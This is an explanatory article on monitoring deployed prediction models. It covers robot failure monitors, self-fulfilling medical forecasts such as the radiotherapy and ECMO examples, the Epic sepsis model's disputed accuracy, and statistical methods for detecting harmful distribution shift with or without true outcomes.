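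In one simulated test with 75 failures, ReAP's predictor and detector both caught 41 of them. The predictor alone caught another 17, the detector alone caught another 4, and neither caught the remaining 13. With a different controller, both missed 9 of 60 failures. The two parts catch some different failures, but they are not independent checks because both use the detector's representation of the images. When the researchers left three tasks out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy on those tasks was only 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the best competitor.

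A monitor trained on one controller can also perform poorly on another that behaves differently. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on one controller's attempts and tested it on another's, then swapped the controllers. The AUC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.56 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers suggest that one controller often recovered from a missed grasp and the other did not. A monitor trained on few recoveries would misclassify them as failures.

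A monitor that reads the controller's internal activity can be useful, even though it may share the controller's blind spots. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one such monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on a real stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt. The sample is very small, but the controller's internal activity apparently contained signs of trouble that did not change its actions.

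The survey *Physical AI* notes that monitors that predict the future depend on learned dynamics, so they can be wrong in the same way as the robot. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this problem with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained its world model on ordinary ground, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Two existing safety monitors failed to react in time, and the car hit an obstacle.

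One of these monitors, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), measures disagreement among several predictors. Disagreement stayed low because the predictors all made nearly the same wrong prediction. The other monitor checks whether successive safety estimates are consistent with each other. The estimates were consistent because the researchers had trained them inside the same faulty world model.

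Cao and Bansal's own method compares each prediction with the next camera image. When the car reaches the slippery patch, the gap between the two grows sharply. The monitor then takes the lowest safety estimate among all states within roughly that distance of its next prediction. If that estimate is too low, a backup controller takes over. Prediction error is a poor alarm by itself, but here an error triggers an intervention only if it is large enough to put a dangerous state within that distance of the prediction.

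In 480 tests with a real robot arm, the researchers replayed recorded attempts to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they delayed the camera images, their method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing method. The method can react only after a prediction has turned out wrong, so it saves the car on the slippery patch only if the car begins to slide while there is still room to steer.

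## Medical forecasts that cause the outcome they predict

A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes is harder to interpret when the predictions change the outcomes. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient will probably die may stop treatment, and the patient may die as a result. Researchers call this performative prediction, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a medical model can harm patients in this way while its measured accuracy stays the same or improves.

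### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The therapy has side effects, and experts advise the hospital to treat fewer people, so it decides to reserve the therapy for the patients likely to live longest. Its researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

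The example has no numbers, so suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. In the records, 80% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived six months, and the model learns these rates exactly. The hospital then starts giving radiotherapy only when the predicted chance of surviving six months is above 50%, so patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get it.

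But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. Suppose radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours, and that survival with a fast-growing tumour falls to 20% without it.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 80% (treated) | 80% (treated) |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |
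| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The AUC measures discrimination. Here it is the chance that a random survivor had a higher predicted survival than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, there are 100 patients with each tumour type. Before the change, 80 of the 120 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60 of the 80 patients who died had fast-growing ones. The survivor therefore ranks higher in 80/120 × 60/80 = 50% of pairs. Another 42% are ties, so the AUC is 0.71. After the change, 80 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones. The survivor now ranks higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%, so the AUC is 0.80.

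The forecast of 40% was correct for the patients in the records, all of whom had received radiotherapy. The hospital mistakenly treated it as a forecast of how little patients with fast-growing tumours would gain from treatment. Withholding radiotherapy lowered their survival by 20 percentage points, while the patients who kept the therapy would have survived at the same rate without it. The best policy was the opposite one, treating only fast-growing tumours. It would also have halved the number of treatments, and survival would have stayed at 60%. The hospital's policy led to ten more deaths per 100 patients than the best policy would have.

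This is a silent failure. Staff who tracked the AUC would see a model that ranked patients better than it did at launch.

### When a rising AUC means harm

The main theorem covers a deliberately simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the patient feature that the model uses each have two possible values. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only the group with the higher prediction. The mix of patients stays the same, and each group includes some patients who have the outcome and some who don't.

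Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This always happens if the treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group of patients. Suppose the model predicts survival, the treatment helps everyone, and the hospital now treats only the group with the higher predicted survival. If it used to treat no one, survival rises in that group. If it used to treat everyone, survival falls in the other group. Either way, the gap between the groups moves in the direction the model predicted. The result holds whatever the AUC was before deployment. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC falls.

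A model is harmful if its policy takes treatment away from a group that the treatment helps or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. The policy changes treatment for only one group, so harm to that group also worsens the overall result. Whether a model is harmful in this sense doesn't depend on its accuracy on old records, so a successful validation study doesn't guarantee that the policy will help.

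A rise in AUC can accompany either harm or benefit, depending on what the model predicts and which patients the hospital treated before it started using the model.

| Model predicts | New policy | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat patients with high predictions | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Treat patients with high predictions | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
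| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat patients with high predictions | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat patients with high predictions | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy hospital is in the top row. In the bottom row, a hospital starts giving a drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Only those patients' care has changed, so if the AUC rises, the drug must have raised their risk.

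The researchers also simulated many combinations of treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help on average. Some models were harmful despite a steady or rising AUC, even without extreme treatment effects and even where the effect hardly differed between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

### What calibration reveals

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration is a better way to detect the problem than checking the AUC. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive, and anyone who compared the two figures would notice. However, hospitals check calibration much less often than discrimination.

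A second theorem shows that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. The prediction for each group is fixed, so it can't match the group's survival rate both before and after deployment if that rate changes. A loss of calibration can therefore show that a model has changed outcomes, but not whether they got better or worse.

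Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, but this is true only of the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital had predicted death instead of survival and treated only patients whose risk was above 50%. It would have stopped treating slow-growing tumours, and half the patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them. Survival, calibration and AUC would all have stayed the same.

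Retraining can also hide the harm. If engineers notice the mismatch and retrain the radiotherapy model on the new records, it will predict 20% for fast-growing tumours. That is still below 50%, so the policy doesn't change. The new model is well calibrated and has an AUC of 0.80, but the same patients still go without treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this loop with ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hypothetical model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance above 10%, so this patient goes without it and dies. After several years of such cases, a retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime,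 but the hospital can't find out because it never gives ECMO to these patients.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would stop the forecast from sinking towards 0%. But if the hospital follows the rule strictly, the only transplant patients left in the data are those from before it used the model, and the forecast stays at 9% however much the therapy improves.

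### What the assumptions leave out

Real models use many features, and most hospitals treat some patients of a given kind and not others. In that case, both groups' care can change at once, and the table no longer gives an answer. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 60% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 40% in another group of equal size. A hospital that treats a random half of each group has survival rates of 70% and 30%. If it then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, the rates become 80% and 20%. The AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but overall survival stays at 50% because the first group's gain offsets the second group's loss.

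The theorems also don't cover harm to subgroups that the model's features don't identify. A shift in the mix of patients can change the AUC too, regardless of the policy's effects.

Doctors may also ignore the model. *When impact trials are not feasible* distinguishes decisive models, whose threshold determines who gets treatment, from assistive ones, which only inform the doctor and patient. The theorems apply to decisive models. In *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the path from model to patient into three steps: whether the doctor considers the recommendation, what the doctor decides, and whether the patient receives the treatment. They point out that the result depends on which recommendations doctors reject, as well as on the share they follow.

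For example, suppose doctors at the radiotherapy hospital reject 20 of the model's 200 recommendations. About four more people survive if the doctors give radiotherapy to 20 patients with fast-growing tumours after all, but survival doesn't change if they instead withhold it from 20 patients with slow-growing tumours. Medical records often show only the treatment a patient received. The doctor might have chosen that treatment without the model, so an analyst can't tell from such records how far the model influenced care.

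### Evidence from intensive care

Van Amsterdam and colleagues support their theorems with simulations, not with records from a hospital that used such a model. But doctors do use this kind of decision rule. For instance, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor forecast from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

The closest evidence of harm concerns doctors' own forecasts. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025) followed 2,391 people who were comatose after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed their cases and judged that 913 (64%) had some chance of recovery. That chance may often have been small, and nobody can check the experts' estimates, because the patients died.

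*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change only how it comes about. When doctors withdraw treatment because they predict death, some of the patients who die would have recovered with continued treatment, and others would have died a few days later anyway. Both groups appear in the records as correct predictions, so doctors can't learn from those records how often they are wrong. Patients whose treatment continues are more informative. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2026), by Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, studied such patients at several centres.

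The ICH score for bleeding in the brain raises the same problem. It runs from zero to six and combines the patient's age and level of consciousness with the size and position of the bleed. According to *The critical care management of spontaneous intracranial hemorrhage* (2016), most early deaths in these patients happen because doctors withhold or withdraw life support, and the association between these decisions and early death is particularly strong when the score is high. The score may therefore appear accurate partly because doctors act on it. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (2025) notes that the original description of the score included a warning against using it to predict outcomes.

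*Predictors of do-not-attempt-resuscitation decisions* reports that patients with brain haemorrhage who receive an early order not to attempt resuscitation get less active treatment overall and are more likely to die. Doctors probably give such orders to sicker patients, so the difference in deaths doesn't measure any harm from the orders. Concern about the difference still led to a change in the American guidelines in 2007, and current advice is to avoid these orders before the second full day in hospital.

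Other evidence is more favourable to prediction models. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), a systematic review of models in clinical use, found that assessments of their impact consistently reported success. But many of the models had a high risk of bias, and the review recommends including the AUC and calibration plots in impact assessments.

### Predicting outcomes under each treatment

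The radiotherapy hospital needed two forecasts for each patient, one with treatment and one without. For slow-growing tumours, both would have been 80%. For fast-growing ones, they would have been 40% with treatment and 20% without. Doctors could then have weighed a gain of 0 or 20 percentage points against the side effects.

Balcarcel and colleagues call this approach prediction under intervention. The best data for it come from randomised trials. Records of ordinary care can also work, but only if they include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Otherwise, a treatment that doctors give mainly to healthier patients will look better than it is. The radiotherapy hospital's records would have been no use because it had treated everyone. A model trained on them would have had no data on what happens without treatment, just as the warehouse robot had no record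 of a fast descent, so any prediction about untreated patients would have been a guess.

### Testing the policy on patients

The most direct test is a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns some doctors or hospitals to use the model and others to work without it. Researchers then judge the model by comparing how patients fare in the two groups, not by its AUC. At the radiotherapy hospital, they would see 50% survival with the model and 60% without it.

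Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a different experiment, which tests whether predictions affect outcomes at all. It assigns predictions to cases at random, before anyone trains a model, and compares the results. Let s be the sum of the two outcome rates and d the difference between them. At the usual 5% significance level, they estimate the minimum number of cases in each group as

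N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²).

Detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 50% takes an N of about 190, and detecting a fall from 60% to 59% takes about 18,500. With N cases per group, the test still misses the effect about half the time, because the average result only just reaches significance. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many cases. In a hospital, the experiment would also mean treating some patients according to random forecasts, which would rarely be ethical. Randomising access to a real model avoids this problem.

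Trials are expensive, though, and can take years, so the hospital may have replaced the model by the time one ends. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) examines what a trial of some models can show about an untested one, which requires extra assumptions. One is that people trust a better-performing model more, and that this added trust improves outcomes when a prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong. The radiotherapy model shows how this assumption could fail, since its forecasts were accurate but more trust in them would have caused more deaths.

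Where a trial isn't possible, hospitals can track deaths and treatment rates, overall and in subgroups they choose in advance. The radiotherapy hospital would have seen survival fall by ten points as half its patients stopped getting treatment. Other changes in care often happen at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead, but it would still have been more informative than the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI has concentrated on predictive performance.

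### When successful treatment makes a good model look wrong

A useful forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give the patient fluids and steroids, and the patient's blood pressure never drops. The prediction was right about what would have happened without treatment, but it counts as a false alarm in the records.

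Suppose a model correctly predicts that, without early treatment, 60% of one group of patients and 10% of an equally large second group would develop low blood pressure. The hospital used to treat no one early and now treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which cuts the rate in the high-risk group to 20%. The rate across all patients falls from 35% to 15%. But the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates patients who develop low blood pressure from those who don't, falls from 0.77 to 0.60, and the model seems to overestimate the high-risk group's risk threefold.

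Engineers might respond by withdrawing the model or retraining it. A retrained model would predict 20% for the high-risk group, the hospital would stop treating those patients early, and the rate would return to 60%. Retraining again would restore the early treatment, and the cycle would repeat. To avoid this, the model needs to predict what each patient's risk would be without early treatment, and its developers need a way to check that prediction when most high-risk patients get treated.

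Treatment hasn't altered the outcomes of untreated patients, so a model can be checked on them alone. But they are mostly low-risk, so the model's AUC or error rate among them is a poor guide to its performance on patients in general. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore checks calibration instead, by comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk.

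This works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to underlying risk. The second allows doctors to use information that isn't in the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, among patients with a correct predicted risk of 30%, doctors might spot and treat the sickest, so that only 25% of the untreated patients have the event. If that five-point gap never changes, a later rise from 25% to 35% still reflects a ten-point increase in risk. The monitor adds up evidence of such changes patient by patient and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit.

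The researchers tried the monitor on records of 2,434 surgical patients, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients as untreated if they received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020, though evidence had been building since May. The alarm was plausible, because the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and the anaesthesia department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs. But the researchers had set the monitor to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm. They also used old records, so the test doesn't show how the monitor performs when doctors act on the model's predictions.

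*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of monitoring a prediction model on simulated hospital patients. The model predicted whether a patient would have to return to the hospital within 30 days, and doctors could book an early follow-up appointment to prevent it. A monitor that ignored the effect of these appointments reacted fastest when risk rose for everyone, because the appointments had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in other cases.

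One correction gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their risk. If doctors leave one in ten high-risk patients without an appointment, each of those patients counts as ten. The estimate then depends on a few people, and the correction fails if doctors book appointments for every high-risk patient. A check for overconfident predictions within subgroups doesn't need these weights, and it was consistently the best at detecting problems among the methods that accounted for treatment. Its alarms are harder to interpret, since the cause may be one small subgroup or a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

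All these methods need some patients whose doctors didn't follow the usual pattern. In the 2022 simulations, Feng and colleagues varied how much doctors trusted the model. When risk changed most among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later if doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it, because hardly any untreated high-risk patients remained to observe. One proposed solution is to withhold the model's recommendations from some patients at random. This is hard to justify when the recommendations lead to effective treatment, and Feng and colleagues suggest it only where it is ethical.

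## Alarms for deployed models when true outcomes are not yet known

Until a hospital learns the outcomes, it acts on model predictions that nobody has checked against them, and some hospitals never make that check.

### The Epic sepsis alert

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a score exceeds the threshold the hospital has chosen. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital, using a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

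Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospital stays, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 of them, or 67%. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. It also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already acted. The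 Michigan researchers excluded scores from after that point, since an alert is of little use once treatment has begun.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It added that the alert would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed at least as many cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUC, which covers every threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a study of 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths,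 but this link doesn't establish that the alerts caused the reduction.

Results for the same version varied widely at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model identified 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, each site's threshold was set so that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those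 thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was ready, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the chosen threshold caught only about 42% of the total. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar balance for an Epic model across another 31,951 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and caught 62% of cases, with six false alerts for every true one.

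In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### Shifts that matter and shifts that don't

Doctors can usually tell after a hospital stay whether the patient had sepsis, so the Michigan check would have been possible years earlier. Other users have to wait longer. A bank may need 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower will repay, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026).

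While they wait for true outcomes, engineers often monitor the model's inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes changes in the data as a common stand-in for performance when labels are missing. But many changes in the data do no harm. A harmful shift is a change in the data's distribution that makes the model's errors worse.

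*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between harmless and harmful changes with a hypothetical sepsis model that uses only a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the model still does well, because its training data included many young adults and their risk is easy to predict. If the new patients are much older than any in the training data, its errors grow. Both cases are examples of covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. Errors also grow if a new microbe causes especially severe illness in children, even though the patients' ages stay the same. This is concept shift, a change in the link between inputs and outcomes.

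With enough data, a statistical test will detect even a trivial covariate shift. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

Repeated testing causes false alarms too. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, if the days are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solved this for users who do get labels. Their monitor calculates an upper limit for the model's error before launch and a lower limit for its average error since launch. It raises an alarm when

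lower limit since launch > upper limit before launch + tolerance,

where the tolerance is the amount of deterioration that the users are willing to accept. The lower limit is wide enough to hold at every moment at once. If the users choose a 5% false-alarm rate, it therefore applies to the whole life of the monitor, however often they look.

The monitor responds slowly after a long good period because it averages over all cases since launch. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of its first 900 cases and 20% of later ones, and the tolerance is two percentage points. The average passes 12% only after another 225 cases, and the monitor needs still more to establish this with statistical confidence. If the good period had lasted 9,000 cases, the average would have taken another 2,250 to pass 12%.

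All such alarms also depend on the performance figure from before launch. At Michigan, Epic's labels explain much of the gap between that figure and the model's measured performance, and the model may have been poor from its first day. A monitor that used the same labels could have found no deterioration and raised no alarm.

### A second model that estimates the first one's errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the labelled test for users who get no labels after launch. They trained a second model on old labelled cases to estimate the size of the first model's errors. Estimating the errors can be easier than the original task. For example, if the first model does badly on one group of patients, the second only has to identify that group.

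The estimates are usually poor, so the monitor uses them only to sort cases into high and low error, and it flags the high ones. The researchers use labelled data to choose the cutoff that catches the most high errors while keeping low-error cases to a small share of those flagged. After launch, the monitor tracks the share of cases it flags.

Suppose 10% of the old cases had high errors. The second model flags 9% of those cases, with 7.2% correctly flagged and 1.8% falsely flagged. After launch, the flagged share rises to 20%. If false flags still make up no more than 1.8% of cases, at least 18.2% must have high errors, up from 10%, and an alarm is justified.

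The guarantee against false alarms depends on false flags not becoming a larger share of all cases after launch, which nobody can check without labels. Suppose the hospital starts to admit a group of patients who look difficult but whom the first model handles well. False flags could rise to 12% of cases while the share of cases with high errors fell to 8%, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they report that violations were small in realistic tests.

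They tested the flags on four data sets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed most of one group of cases from the training data, such as those with a high value for some feature, then created a shift by gradually bringing the group back. The second models explained less than 30% of the variation in error, but the flags still caught 40% to 90% of the high errors, both before and after the shift. False flags almost always made up less than a quarter of all flags, though they sometimes reached 40%. The tests were favourable in one respect, because every shift brought back cases that were rare in training, and such cases tend to look unusual.

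### Disagreement among plausible models

Training data rarely settle on one model. Many would fit the old cases about equally well and differ only on unfamiliar ones, so growing disagreement among them can be a sign that the deployed model has reached cases it knows little about. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, base a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works in three steps:

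1. **Train.** A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns the list into a prediction. Instead of one set of values for the final layer, training produces a probability distribution over plausible sets. The deployed model uses their average prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** The engineers draw a batch of familiar cases that they kept out of training. They sample many alternative sets of predictions, count how often each differs from the deployed model's, and record the highest rate of disagreement. They repeat this for many batches to learn what is normal.
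3. **Deploy.** The monitor collects a batch of new cases of the same size and calculates the highest rate of disagreement in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result is above, say, 90% of the normal ones.

The monitor needs neither labels nor the original training data after launch, which helps where privacy rules restrict the use of patients' records. Alternative models that differ only in the final layer mostly agree, so the researchers add randomness by drawing each answer according to the model's predicted probabilities. This weakens the monitor because disagreement then partly reflects the model's confidence, and there will be little disagreement when the model is confident but wrong.

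If nothing has changed, a monitor with a 10% limit raises a false alarm in about 10% of batches. The researchers also prove a limit for harmless shifts, for an idealised version that searches every plausible model for a task with two possible answers. With a chosen rate α, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) × a term of order exp(−nε₀² + d),

where n is the number of training cases, d measures how flexible the plausible models are, and ε₀ is a safety margin for error in training. If ε₀ is 0.05, then ε₀² is 0.0025 and, constants aside, the extra term starts to shrink only when n exceeds 400d. This is realistic for simple models, but large neural networks are so flexible that the formula says little about them.

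The limit on false alarms also applies to each batch separately. If each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a hospital that runs ten independent checks has a 65% chance of at least one.

The proof defines a harmless shift as one that doesn't increase disagreement. This definition matches real accuracy only if the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same and any rise in disagreement is large compared with the size of the shift. Nguyen and colleagues also identify harmful shifts that the method can't detect no matter how many cases it collects. If the plausible models already disagree as much on familiar cases as they ever do on the new ones, the method flags these shifts about as rarely as it raises false alarms. A more accurate original model makes this less likely.

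The table shows how often D3M and Detectron detected shifts known to be harmful, with a 10% limit on false alarms. Detectron is an older method that retrains models after launch and needs the original data.

| Data | Cases per check | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% |
| | 20 | 25% | 57% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% |
| Everyday photographs, new collection | 10 | 40% | 37% |
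| | 20 | 45% | 54% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Lymph-node slides, other hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% |
| | 20 | 93% | 100% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% |

The averages overstate D3M's reliability on heart disease. With 50 cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs, so a hospital that trained the monitor once might get a good one or a poor one.

The researchers also used records from general hospital wards to test a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on patients from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its accuracy barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while some competing methods raised many. They then trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with more and more patients of other ages. Accuracy fell clearly, and all the methods, including D3M, raised the alarm.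 The ward evidence therefore favours D3M mainly because it raised few false alarms. A hospital that can trace its patients would in any case know the true outcomes after two weeks.

### What no monitor can detect without outcomes

Imagine two hospitals that use the same model and whose patients look the same in the records. At the first, the model is as accurate as ever. At the second, a new strain of bacteria has doubled the risk for patients with the same readings, so the model now underestimates it. A monitor without the true outcomes receives only the readings and predictions, which follow the same pattern at both hospitals. It will therefore raise an alarm equally often at both, whatever it calculates. If its designers limit the chance of a false alarm at the first hospital to 5%, its chance of detecting the failure at the second is also at most 5%.

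More data doesn't help, because it would still look the same at both hospitals. A second model doesn't help either, because its output also depends only on the readings. Amoukou and colleagues' monitor would flag the same share of patients at both hospitals, and D3M would measure the same disagreement.

The argument also applies to patients unlike any in the training data. Suppose both hospitals begin to admit much older people, and the model happens to be right about them at one hospital and wrong at the other. The records still look alike, so a monitor can't raise an alarm at one hospital but not the other. Any method for separating harmful from harmless shifts without labels has to assume something about how the old cases relate to the new ones.

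Solozobov tested four measures on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lender, covering 11 years. The measures tracked the applicants' features, the model's scores and its confidence. They changed when Solozobov altered the applicants' features, but did not change at all in any period when Solozobov altered only which loans went bad. The second result was inevitable because none of the measures uses loan outcomes, so the experiment confirms the logic but does not show how often outcomes change while applicants' features stay the same.

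The link between inputs and outcomes often changes along with the inputs themselves. A new strain might also cause unusual fevers or bring in more children, and a monitor could detect that. Recording more inputs makes detection more likely, but engineers can't know in advance which measurement will reveal the next change, so the only general solution is to obtain some true outcomes.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

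Prinster and colleagues' method uses true outcomes as they arrive. It treats monitoring as a series of bets by an imaginary gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and can expect to win money only if something has changed.

Each time an outcome becomes known, the monitor calculates how far the prediction missed and compares that miss with those from the old cases. It then calculates p, which is roughly the share of misses at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but small values become more common if the model has become worse. Suppose a gambler bets on small values, and each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. A p of 0.1 turns 1 into 1.4, and a p of 0.9 turns it into 0.6. When nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the gambler cannot expect a profit.

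Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of ever multiplying the stake by c in such a fair game is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). If the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

How long a correct alarm takes depends on how much worse the errors have become. With the 1.5 − p bet, the stake needs at least 12 cases to reach 100. If every new error falls in the worse half of the old ones, it takes about 21 cases. If only 60% do, it takes about 650. Halving the bet reduces that to about 310 because the losses are smaller. The real monitor therefore splits the stake among several bets and moves money between them.

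In this basic version, the gambler can profit from any change, so the harmless arrival of more young adults would also raise an alarm. *WATCH* corrects for this by weighting the old cases. If patients under 30 made up 10% of the old cases and make up 20% of the new ones, each old case under 30 counts double, and the others count slightly less. The gambler now profits only if the misses are larger than this change in ages would explain.

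A second gambler bets only on the inputs. In the simulated sepsis examples, this combination told the three situations apart:

- With more young adults, the input gambler won and the main one didn't, so there was no alarm.
- With much older patients, the weights had almost no comparable old cases to work with, and both gamblers won.
- With the microbe that was severe in children, only the main gambler won, which pointed to a change in the link between age and risk.

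Amodei and colleagues had warned about reweighting because it can't be tested without labels, but here engineers can use the labels to test it. With reweighting, however, the guarantee on false alarms covers only shifts that the weights describe correctly, and engineers have to estimate the weights. The method's developers also corrected their theory after publication, adding a key assumption missing from earlier versions. They say the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

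The alarm based only on inputs needs no labels, so it can react at once. The main alarm needs the true outcomes and can't react until they are known. A lender who learns about repayment after two years would get that alarm two years late.

### Correcting estimated losses with a few true outcomes

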